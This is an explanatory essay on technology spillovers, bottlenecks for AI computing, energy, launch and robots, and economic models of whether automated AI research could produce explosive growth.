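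Youn and colleagues also checked how often inventors combined technologies from different classes, the broader groups that contain the codes. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one class. That share fell to about 30% after the Second World War, but began to rise around 1970 and returned to about half. If distant technologies had been converging in those decades, the share should have kept falling. But the codes are an imperfect guide, since 20 of the 24 codes on the patent for recombinant DNA, one of the foundations of biotechnology, came from a single class.

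### Does invention spread from one field to the next?

Patents cite earlier patents, so citations provide a rough map of which fields learn from which. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used 1.8 million American patents to test whether the map predicts later invention. They drew the map from citations made before 1995. Then they estimated how many patents each field should produce from 1995 to 2004, given recent patenting in the fields it usually cites:

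expected patents in field A = sum over other fields B of (A's usual citations per patent in B) × (recent patents in B)

Inventors patented about as much in chemical coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology between 1975 and 1984. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew heavily on electrical measuring and testing, while coatings drew on a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew much faster in the miscellaneous chemicals than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, patenting in coatings grew twice as fast as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

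Acemoglu and colleagues found that expected patenting accounted for 55% of the differences in actual patenting across 36 broad fields. Much of that could reflect big fields staying big. When they looked only at changes within each field, the figure fell to 14%. With narrower fields, when patenting in the fields that a field draws on was 10% higher, its own patenting was about 3.5% higher.

A boom in demand could raise patenting in linked fields without any knowledge passing between them. To check for this, Acemoglu and colleagues compared how much a field is influenced by the fields it cites and by the fields that cite it. The cited fields mattered more, which suggests that knowledge does flow between fields. But the results hold only if at least some computer and communications fields stay in the data, so they may depend heavily on one unusually dynamic area.

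An invention mostly influences later work in its own field. One year after an invention, 62% of the patents that cite it belong to the same narrow class, and 81% belong to the same broad category, of which there are six. After ten years, the shares are still 51% and 75%. In a summary of the work, Kerr (2016) writes that advances can affect nearby fields significantly "but rarely those very far away". A typical software advance is therefore unlikely to improve rocket engines much, although a general-purpose technology could be an exception.

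Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, studied growth rates with 9.83 million patents in about 650 fields. Their model reduces to

growth in a field = contribution of its own research + β × average growth of its sources

The sources include the field's own earlier work, and each is weighted by its share of the field's citations. β is the fraction of the sources' growth that passes on to the field.

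Pichler and colleagues illustrate the model with two fields that each draw half their knowledge from the other, with β at 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first field and 5% in the second, and knowledge grows by 2.75% and 4.25%. If growth in the first field's research effort doubles to 4%, knowledge grows by 4.25% in that field and 4.75% in the other. If each field had drawn only on itself, knowledge growth would have risen from 2% to 4% in the first and stayed at 5% in the second. The two growth rates rise by two percentage points in total either way, so in this example connecting the fields spreads the benefit of extra research but doesn't increase it.

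Estimates of β from the real data range from 0.85 for one-year growth to 0.94 for ten-year growth. These values indicate a strong link but are below 1, the point at which growth would run away. The estimates compare linked fields over the same years, so some of the link could come from shared causes. For instance, a patent office that cleared its backlog would raise growth in every field at once.

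Forecasting is a tougher test. Pichler and colleagues used data up to 2002 to predict patenting in each year from 2003 to 2017. On average, the errors from their network model were smaller than those from extending each field's own past, and the difference was about 20% of the actual number of patents. The network model did better in 63% of fields. It was statistically significantly better in 41% of fields and significantly worse in 18%. Adding data on how each field's neighbours grew after 2002 raised the average advantage to 28%.

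Some evidence also points to feedback loops between fields. *Technology networks* compares fields that belong to self-reinforcing groups, or depend on them, with all other fields. The first set initially produced about twice as many patents per field as the rest, and by 2011 about ten times as many. The loops may have made these fields more inventive, but fields with more patents also attract more citations, which makes them more likely to be part of a loop.

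All of these studies count patents, and patent counts can rise without products getting much better. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) adds that patent laws and examination procedures influence who cites whom.

### What solar panels borrowed from other industries

Costs are a more direct measure of progress. The cost of solar panels has fallen by more than 99% since the 1970s, according to MIT's *Surprisingly diverse innovations led to dramatically cheaper solar panels* (2025). *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* (Kavlak, Klemun and colleagues, 2025) breaks the cost of a home solar system into parts such as silicon, wire and installers' time. It identifies 81 innovations that changed these parts and traces the industries they came from.

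Chipmaking supplied several important innovations used in solar panels, including a method of pulling a large single crystal out of molten silicon. Others came from electronics, metallurgy and the oil industry. Solar companies usually had to adapt what they borrowed. Electronics firms already printed metal onto circuits, but most of their silver pastes didn't suit silicon, so researchers had to develop new ones. Anti-reflective coatings for optical equipment had to be made tough enough to survive outdoors.

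The trade publication pv magazine reported that most of the innovations came from outside the solar industry. Even if that is true, a count is a poor measure of their importance, because one entry can cover many small improvements and the savings vary greatly. Wire sawing alone, which wastes less silicon than older slicing methods, cut the cost of panels from $29 to $24 per watt in the 1980s (in 2015 dollars). Kavlak and colleagues warn that they can't determine from their data how much of the total fall came from spillovers. Some of the savings did not come from innovation. For materials other than silicon, they roughly estimated that bulk discounts and the clustering of manufacturers saved the most between 2010 and 2018.

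The solar industry was still borrowing useful innovations decades after it started, so spillovers probably helped keep costs falling. A feedback loop would also require better solar panels to have helped chipmakers in return, a question Kavlak and colleagues leave for future research.

Other industries also helped much less with some parts of the job, such as getting a building permit, which better silicon doesn't speed up. MIT News reports that "soft" technology, meaning the processes for designing and installing a system, contributed far less to the fall in costs than hardware did.

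### Why tightly connected designs improve slowly

A borrowed part is most useful if it fits into a product without disturbing everything else. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, modelled what happens when it doesn't. In their model, changing any part of a product also changes the cost of d − 1 other parts. An engineer picks a part at random and tries a new design, which gives random new costs for that part and the ones it affects. The engineer keeps the design only if their combined cost falls. After many attempts,

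cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. If the number of attempts grows in line with total production, each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/(γd)). The cost halves if γd is 1 and falls by only 7% if γd is 10. If γd is 3 it falls by about 21%, much as Terzi and Nicoli estimated for rocket launches.

Connections between parts slow progress because redesigning one part also changes the costs of others, and their combined cost has to fall. Suppose each new cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and engineers have already cut the cost of every part to 0.1. If a part affects no others, a new design has a 1 in 10 chance of being cheaper. If it affects two others, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, and the chance of that is 0.3³/6, or about 1 in 220.

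In this model, the total number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement, but the connections between them do. When some parts have more connections than others, the part that is slowest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the total cost falls. Costs may then barely change for a long time and drop sharply when someone finally improves that part. A sudden drop in cost can therefore come from a single improvement, without several technologies converging.

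The model weakens the case for expecting a humanoid robot to improve quickly because its hands, motors, batteries and software are all advancing. If a new hand requires new motors and software, each attempt to improve the hand is more likely to fail. But engineers can reduce the number of connections by agreeing on how parts should fit together. Standard container sizes, for example, let the makers of cranes, ships and trucks improve their own equipment separately.

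McNerney and colleagues checked their formula against computer simulations. Applying it to real products is harder, because d depends on how finely one divides a product into parts.

### More researchers for the same progress

If spillovers were very strong, each researcher should achieve more as knowledge and tools improve. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

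The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year, but by 2014 that took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. Bloom and colleagues found declines in most of the other areas they studied:

| | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 10 years |
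| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 6.2–9.9%, depending on which research counts | 7–11 years |
| American agriculture | 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 19 years |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Whole American economy | 1930s–2000s | 5.1% | 14 years |

Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell 41-fold. Agrawal and colleagues cite estimates that annual growth in total factor productivity fell from an average of 1.89% between 1920 and 1970 to 0.40% between 2004 and 2014.

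Chips are the most informative case because chip designers use computers, so each generation of chips helped them design the next. That feedback was too weak to keep progress steady without a growing workforce, though research productivity might have fallen even faster if the feedback had been absent.

The definition expects the same number of researchers to produce the same percentage growth forever. That is a demanding standard, but it is the relevant one for asking whether growth will accelerate. By that standard, each researcher contributed much less in 2014 than in 1971, even though an engineer in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip. A more serious concern is that the chosen measure misses some of what researchers work on, such as chips that use less power. That work probably accounts for some of the decline, but the unmeasured progress would have to be enormous to explain an 18-fold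 fall.

### Centuries of acceleration, then steady growth

Over a much longer period, the world economy does seem to have accelerated. Michael Kremer, who also devised the O-ring model, offered an explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). For most of history, the food supply limited the number of people, so better technology led to a larger population instead of higher incomes. More people meant more potential inventors, and everyone could use what they invented. The population's growth rate should therefore rise in proportion to its size:

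population growth rate = k × population

Kremer compared population size with population growth, using estimates going back to one million BC. He found that each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year. At that rate, a population of one billion would double in 95 years, then again in 48 and again in 24, and would become infinite after about 190 years. The actual population reached one billion around 1804, two billion in 1927, four billion around 1974 and eight billion in 2022, so the doublings took about 123, 47 and 48 years. The formula did reasonably well until the 1970s, but the next doubling took twice as long as it predicted.

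Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated after the last ice age. By 1500, the connected continents of Asia, Europe and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This ranking fits his theory, but it covers only a few regions, and they differed in other ways, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

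David Roodman extended the idea to the value of everything the world produces in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model that allows for random shocks, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In its median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman treated this as a sign that the process is unstable rather than as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades had already been slower than the model predicted.

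The usual explanation for the end of the acceleration is that people had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output stopped producing extra inventors. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the late 1960s and is now below 1%. The leading economies kept growing steadily partly because a larger share of their people became researchers, which made up for much of the fall in research productivity. If this explanation is right, the long acceleration is evidence of a feedback loop between technology and population, and it offers little support for the idea that technologies can speed one another up without more people to develop them.

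The acceleration may also have been less smooth than it is in these models. Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to show whether it was. Estimates of world population before about 1500 are largely guesswork, and estimates of income are worse. When historians fill in missing centuries with smooth curves, a model fitted to those curves may mostly reflect the historians' assumptions.

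The same history could also be read as long periods of fairly steady growth, with abrupt changes when people took up farming and when they industrialised. Roodman's view allows that the last fifty years might be a pause in a long acceleration. If steady growth is instead normal until something as important as farming or industry appears, two past cases are far too few to predict when that will happen.

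## Are computing, energy, robots and launch multiplying now, or waiting for one another?

They are mostly waiting for one another. The AI industry is adding computing capacity much faster than anyone is adding power stations, rockets or robots, and companies are spending heavily to get around whichever is scarcest. The clearest example is the plan to put AI data centres in orbit, which needs cheap launch, light solar panels, radiators, chips and mass-produced satellites at the same time.

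Musk describes these data centres as needing inputs in fixed proportions. On Cheeky Pint he imagined rockets carrying a million tons to orbit each year, with every ton supporting 100 kilowatts of computing. That makes 100 gigawatts (GW) a year, a fifth of average American electricity use, and it would also take 100 GW of solar panels and 100 GW of chips. "You've got to match these things," he said. When he forecast the progress of robots, by contrast, he multiplied three exponentials together.

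### What would a data centre in orbit cost?

The attraction of orbit is sunlight. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is almost never in shadow, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, estimates what 1 GW of computing would cost over five years:

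| | Cost over five years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| On the ground, with its own solar panels and gas | 36.8 |
| On the ground, with its own solar panels and batteries | 42.5 |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | 48.2 |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | 35.0 |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | 30.3 |

The two cheapest orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Every row includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware, which costs the same on Earth or in orbit. If everything else became free, the total would fall by about a third, from $37.6 billion to $25.6 billion. Orbit therefore can't make AI computing many times cheaper unless chips get cheaper too. Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point when he told Musk that energy is only 10–15% of the cost of owning a data centre. If so, making energy ten times cheaper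 would cut the total cost by 9–13.5%.

Improvements in launch price and weight multiply, because the cost of launching a kilowatt of computing is the price per kilogram times the kilograms per kilowatt. The consultancy BCG puts launch at about $1,500 per kilogram today and the cost of launching 1 GW at roughly $30 billion, which implies 20 kilograms per kilowatt. If the price fell to $100 per kilogram and the weight halved, launching 1 GW would cost $1 billion, a thirtyfold improvement. But if hardware stayed at Forethought's figure of $25.6 billion, the combined cost of launch and hardware would fall only by about half, from about $56 billion to $27 billion.

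BCG and a rival consultancy, Bain & Company, have made their own estimates, and the three disagree about what stands in the way:

| | Forethought | BCG | Bain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch price today, per kilogram | about $1,500 | about $1,500 | about $600 |
| When orbit matches the ground on cost | at about $100 per kilogram, in 3–5 years if Starship stays on track | not in its forecasts; 1.5 times the cost in a decade, 1.1 times at best | at $50–100 per kilogram, by the mid-2030s |
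| Main obstacle | reusing Starship, then chip supply | cooling and repairs in orbit | launch, and weight per kilowatt |

Some of the disagreement comes from assumptions about launch costs. BCG's forecast of 1.5 times the cost assumes that launch prices fall by 67%, to about $500 per kilogram, although BCG expects them to reach perhaps $100. If Starship works as planned, BCG estimates that the premium would shrink to 10–20%. Bain's figure of $600 may be closer to what a Falcon 9 flight costs SpaceX than to what customers pay. Google forecasts, according to The Next Web, that launch prices may fall below $200 by the mid-2030s, when orbital data centres would cost about as much as the energy for those on the ground.

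These estimates all come from modeling something that nobody has built at scale. All three firms expect the early satellites to mainly run finished AI models rather than train new ones, because training needs much faster links between chips than satellites have.

### Can satellites get rid of the heat?

Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A surface at temperature T (in degrees above absolute zero) can radiate at most 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴ watts per square metre. At −40°C, roughly the temperature of the coolant leaving the International Space Station's radiators, the limit is about 170 watts per square metre. At 30°C it is about 480 watts, so a flat panel of a little over 100 square metres, radiating from both sides, could shed 100 kilowatts.

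BCG says a 100-kilowatt satellite needs about 400 square metres of radiator and that cooling technology won't be fully ready for five to ten years, but it also notes that SpaceX has unveiled radiators of only 110 square metres. SpaceX's first data-centre satellite is supposed to provide up to 150 kilowatts (Dexter 2026, *Высота как у 7-этажного дома, 70 метров солнечных панелей*). If it uses those radiators, the formula gives a temperature of at least 58°C. Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at perhaps 40–60°C, because chips slow down when they get too hot. So the design seems possible on paper, but with little margin at full power.

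Cheaper launch would also reduce the added cost of using poor radiators. Forethought calculates that 1990s radiators would add more than $8 billion per GW with launch at $250 per kilogram, but only $3.5 billion at $100. Cooling therefore seems less of a separate obstacle than BCG suggests, though nobody has flown such radiators at this scale.

Broken chips may be a harder problem. On the ground, a technician can replace a failed chip, but in orbit the power supply and cooling that served it are wasted too. Forethought assumes, based on a large Meta cluster, that 9% of the computing capacity fails each year, which leaves 62% after five years (0.91⁵). Musk thinks running the chips on the ground first would identify most of the defective ones. BCG expects robotic repair to be more than ten years away, partly because few satellites need it yet. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described this problem,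 in which two industries would each invest more if the other went first.

### Starship and the first satellites

The three estimates depend on Starship, SpaceX's very large rocket. It has a booster and an upper stage, called the ship, and SpaceX wants to fly both many times. Forethought's figures imply that a booster costs about $60 million and a ship about $30 million, so

cost per flight = $60 million / flights per booster + $30 million / flights per ship + operating cost

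If the booster and ship each fly ten times and operations cost $5 million per flight, a flight carrying 150 tonnes costs $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram. If the booster flies ten times but each ship only once, the cost is about $228 per kilogram. That is below the roughly $250 at which Forethought estimates solar power in orbit would compete with off-grid power on the ground, but above the $100 needed for the whole data centre. To reach $100, SpaceX has to reuse the ship as well, so the ship must survive re-entry at more than 1,400°C without expensive repairs.

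Starship has made real progress this autumn. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released 26 Starlink satellites, though an engine problem cut the mission short (Hill, *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*, 2026). On the next flight, the launch tower caught the ship for the first time when it returned after 22 and a half hours. The booster was also meant to return to the tower but came down in the sea (Xinhua, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test*, 2026). SpaceX is still some way from flying the same ship ten times at low cost.

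On 25 November the US Federal Communications Commission licensed SpaceX to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, a project called Starmind. To meet the first deadline, SpaceX needs only one satellite in orbit by November 2033 (Canales 2026, *Starmind*). A week after the licence was granted, the chipmaker NVIDIA announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for the satellites (Wall 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). SpaceX plans to start launching in early 2027, and in August Musk promised 10 GW in space by the end of 2027 (Васин 2026, *SpaceX готовит «звездный разум»*).

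Putting 10 GW in orbit would take about 67,000 satellites of 150 kilowatts each. SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlinks in 2025. Even if each tonne supported 100 kilowatts, as Musk hopes, 10 GW would need about 670 Starship launches carrying 150 tonnes each. By Canales's count, regulators have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year. Those could carry 2.2 GW a year if Musk's hope is met, or 1.1 GW at the present satellite weight given by BCG. Forethought's estimate is about 0.5 GW.

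Canales concludes that SpaceX will get no further than a pilot fleet. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX says in its own filing that its goal of 100 GW a year needs thousands of launches annually. SpaceX also warned investors in the filing that the project "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Gizmodo, citing Reuters. Forethought thinks regulators will more likely than not raise the limit. In its slow scenario, 18 Starships each fly every six days, making 1,095 flights and launching about 4 GW during 2031. In its fast scenario, up to 100 GW is in orbit by the end of 2030. The scenarios differ so much because nobody knows how soon a ship can fly again. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told Scientific American that SpaceX would probably make Starship work, but later than some fans expect.

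The case for putting data centres in orbit also weakens if the energy supply on the ground improves. Bain lists worsening shortages of power and permits on Earth among the conditions that would help orbital data centres. Energy and launch are partly substitutes here, like canals and railways, although people who talk about convergence usually list them together as if progress in each made the other more valuable. A breakthrough in power on the ground could remove the demand for many launches.

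### Electricity first, then chips

In February 2026, Musk put electricity first in his list of limits. He expected chip production to outpace the power supply by the end of the year, with chips "piling up" because nobody could turn them on. Utilities take a year just to study a request for a large connection. Companies can build their own gas plants, as xAI did for its Colossus 2 data centre, but gas turbine makers were sold out through 2030. The hardest parts to get were the turbines' blades and vanes, which only three companies could cast. Musk thought SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make their own.

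He expected chips to be the limit once rockets had solved the power problem, and he worried most about memory chips. A new chip factory takes about five years to reach high-volume production with few defects, and he had already booked all the capacity he could.

Forethought agrees that power is tight. Connecting to the grid takes up to five years in many American regions, and turbines have long waiting lists. But it estimates that a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries, which needs neither, costs only 13% more than one on the grid. When chips are most of the bill, an owner should be willing to pay that to avoid leaving them idle. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, objects that flat electricity output is a policy choice, which governments could reverse. Musk would reply that American tariffs on solar panels are several hundred per cent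 and that permits for the large areas of land needed are hard to get. Both are real obstacles, but they also result from policy.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These figures don't show whether chips are now piling up, because Epoch counts chips when companies sell them, whether they are in use or in a warehouse. SpaceX, at least, expects to find more power. In October it was confident of adding 10 GW of computing next year, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is more than ten times the 946 megawatts that Epoch gives for Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, though some of it may be the computing Musk has promised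 in orbit.

The scarce input also depends on the country. Epoch's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than NVIDIA, so another power station would do little for AI in China, though it might help a great deal in Tennessee.

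### How fast is each input growing?

| | Latest growth | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 | 5½ months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months |
| Mass launched into orbit | 31% a year since 2020 | 2½ years |
| Robots of all kinds | about 12% a year | 6 years |
| Electricity output outside China | nearly flat, according to Musk | – |

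The first row comes from Epoch's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026). Epoch attributes much of the growth to newer chips and expects it to slow. The launch figure comes from the University of Cambridge. The robot figure comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which reports that the world's stock of robots took six years to double. Forethought also reports that manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total. A single large car factory can make 100,000 cars in ten months.

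Robots are improving faster than one would guess from how many there are. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In the same month the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks.

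Kremer's O-ring model shows why a 96% success rate per step may not be enough. If a job needs ten such steps in a row, and one failure spoils it, the robot finishes only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). At 61% per step, it would almost never finish. A robot that notices its mistake and tries again would do much better, so the ability to recover may be worth more than another percentage point of accuracy. Better AI complements robots by making each one more valuable, but robots can't do much for the economy while factories produce so few of them.

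The build-out has had only a small effect on the American economy so far. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. The investment is among the largest in peacetime American history, but most of the money goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Information technology added far more to output during the surge of 1995–2004.

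### What if robots could build robots?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages through which slow physical growth might eventually become much faster. In the first, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors. Forethought guesses that better-instructed workers could double output, better-run firms could triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs could double it again, for a gain of about tenfold. In the second, robots and other machines replace human labour entirely and build more of themselves. In the third, nanotechnology allows tiny machines to build things even faster, because small objects take less time to make.

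Forethought expects this physical expansion to start later and move more slowly than rapid progress in AI. Physical work is more varied than AI research, and companies have less data about how people do it. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system almost at once, while making millions of robots takes years. Robot technology is probably also improving more slowly than AI software.

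There are two estimates of how long the first doubling would take. The first starts from American manufacturers, which produce about $2.6 of value a year for every $5.4 of factories and equipment. If they used all of that value to build more factories, they could double in about two years, and Forethought thinks AI management could cut this to a year or less. The second compares a robot with a worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. New factories take longer than that to build, so the estimate rises to about a year. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and its conclusion varies between "on the order of a year" and "a few years".

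After that, growth would speed up as robots got cheaper. Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. Forethought thinks the growth rate could double after every one to five doublings, which would make the total between two and ten years. It suggests a limit on how fast robots could double based on biology, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

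The calculation that a robot pays for itself in five months uses today's wages, which is probably its weakest assumption. Ten thousand robots could each earn $240,000 a year, but a billion could do so only if the supply of land, minerals and electricity grew with them. As robot labour became plentiful, its price would fall, and the robots' share of income would shrink, just as computing's did.

The estimate from manufacturing leaves out the mines, power lines and ports that factories depend on. If every dollar of new factory also needed a dollar of these, the doubling time would rise from two years to four. If half of the output went to consumers, growth would be slower still. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years, but those industries started small and drew workers, metals and money from the rest of the economy, which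 the industrial economy as a whole cannot do.

Production can also get more expensive as builders gain experience, as it did with American nuclear reactors. Forethought accepts that a single kind of equipment could hold back everything else if its production improves slowly with experience and it has no good substitute. As in the Tesla factory example, the loop stays weak until robots can do nearly all the work.

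These objections make a first doubling time of several years more plausible than one year, but they don't show that an industrial explosion is impossible. If machines could do every physical job, including mining and building power stations, the supply of human workers would no longer limit economic growth, which has never happened before.

### Which bottlenecks can money remove?

Money removes a bottleneck quickly if many suppliers can make what is scarce and the buyer can install it without waiting for anyone else. xAI brought its Memphis data centre online in 122 days, mostly by supplying its own power. Money may also produce lighter radiators quickly, since nobody had much reason to improve them before.

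Other bottlenecks last because the scarce input depends on something slow. Turbine makers can't expand without more cast blades, and the casting companies need specialised plants. A chip factory needs equipment from a handful of firms and then years of practice. Musk had told TSMC to build more, but he said that TSMC and Samsung, the two largest contract chipmakers, were already building as fast as they could. Permits are different because a government can remove the limit in a day or keep it for decades.

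| Scarce input | Estimated wait | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Power built on site | months, if equipment is available | solar panels and batteries |
| Grid connection | up to 5 years | building off the grid |
| Gas turbines | past 2030 for new orders | more blade makers, or solar |
| New chip factories | about 5 years | more efficient chips and software |
| Starship launches beyond 145 a year | unknown | new permits and reliable reuse |
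| Repairs in orbit | over 10 years | spare capacity on each satellite |

Whether a delayed technology has a substitute often matters more than how long the delay lasts. Orbital operators can launch spare capacity instead of making repairs, and a data centre with enough solar panels doesn't need a turbine. Musk points out that robots and cars can charge at night, when American power stations have about 500 GW to spare, so their computers don't face the same power shortage as a data centre. New chip factories have no comparable substitute, because data centres, satellites and robots all need chips.

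How much a delay matters also depends on how fast everything else is growing. At the present rate, annual sales of AI computing power would grow about sixfold in two years and a hundredfold in five. A two-year wait for power is expensive, but a company that can plan ahead can survive it. A five-year wait for chip factories would probably prevent the hundredfold growth.

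## Could AI that does research break the historical pattern?

AI that does research could break the pattern because it might end the shortage of researchers that has held back earlier feedback loops. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but the industry still needed more and more researchers to keep up the same pace. A company could run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) estimates that one such developer could run the equivalent of at least several million if AI matched expert researchers at about today's running costs.

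Economists disagree about how much AI that does research would speed up economic growth. In one model from 2026, growth becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research and a little of the work elsewhere. In another, published a few weeks earlier, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075.

### Two technologies that speed each other up

The six-year result comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), who treat the economy as a network of technologies in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* The simplest network has two, software (S) and computer hardware (H), and a fixed number of human researchers. Two forces act on each technology:

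growth rate of S = constant × H^(φ_S) / S^(β_S)

growth rate of H = constant × S^(φ_H) / H^(β_H)

The βs measure diminishing returns. If β_S is 1, making software 1% better lowers its growth rate by 1%, because the easy improvements have gone. The φs measure spillovers. If φ_S is 3, making hardware 1% better raises software's growth rate by 3%. Growth is explosive, meaning that it keeps accelerating, when

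β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H

If both βs are 1, φ_S is 3 and φ_H is 0.5, the spillovers multiply to 1.5, which is more than 1, so growth should be explosive. Suppose hardware improves by 10% this year and software by 25%. Better hardware raises software's growth rate by roughly 30%, and software's own diminishing returns lower it by roughly 25%, so software speeds up. Better software raises hardware's growth rate by about 12.5%, and hardware's diminishing returns lower it by about 10%, so hardware also speeds up, and both start next year at a higher growth rate.

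If φ_H drops to 0.2, the spillovers multiply to 0.6. Hardware can then keep up its pace only if software grows at least five times as fast as hardware, but software can keep up its pace only if it grows at most three times as fast. No pair of growth rates meets both conditions, so progress in both technologies eventually slows.

If either spillover is zero, their product is zero, and there won't be an explosion however large the other spillover is. The space programme helped chipmakers in the 1960s, but chips did little to make rockets cheaper for decades afterwards. By this rule, the number of improving technologies matters much less than whether the help eventually returns to the technology it came from.

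### From two technologies to a whole economy

Automation makes the spillovers strong. More efficient software, more chips and faster chips each increase the number of AI researchers that can run at once, and those researchers can work on software, hardware or anything else. Suppose AI does 20% of research tasks and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. Doubling both software efficiency and the supply of chips would quadruple the number of AI researchers, which would raise total research effort by about 32% (4^0.2 ≈ 1.32). If AI did all the tasks, research effort would quadruple.

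With many technologies, one has to add up every route by which progress in one can feed back to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) restates the general condition using a matrix that records, for each pair of technologies, how much a 1% improvement in one raises yearly progress in the other. Growth is explosive when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue exceeds 1. Some mix of improvements raises yearly progress across the technologies in the same proportions as the mix itself, and the eigenvalue is the ratio of those percentage rises to the improvements that caused them. If the ratio is above 1, growth accelerates. The eigenvalues for the two examples above are 1.22 and 0.77, the square roots of 1.5 and 0.6.

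The network also includes money. Better AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and chips. Davidson and colleagues find that this economic loop reinforces the one between technologies, so the two together can pass the threshold even if neither would alone.

The calibrated model puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13%, 17% or 20% automation, depending on the scenario. In a simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

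As Autor pointed out, setting σ at 1 rules out bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues also tried a version with bottlenecks, and report that the result still holds if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Most of the disagreement with economists who expect slow growth is about whether it will spread that fast.

### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti begin with past automation. In their model, making anything requires many tasks, all of them essential, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is well below 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 between machines and labour. A firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes later because, by their estimate, machines' productivity at any given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'. At three points a year, the machine's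 productivity relative to a worker's would be about 34% higher ten years after the switch.

They then calculate what would have happened if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. In the private business sector, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Better tractors add little to an economy's growth if people still do all the typing. Workers' own improvement and every other source of TFP growth together contributed about −0.1% a year.

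No official statistics show which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti got their list by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". They also have to assume that the tasks firms automate at any time have above-average labour costs. The three-point gap between machines and workers was five points in their February draft, and the version of 29 March 2026 includes a warning that the numbers may change again.

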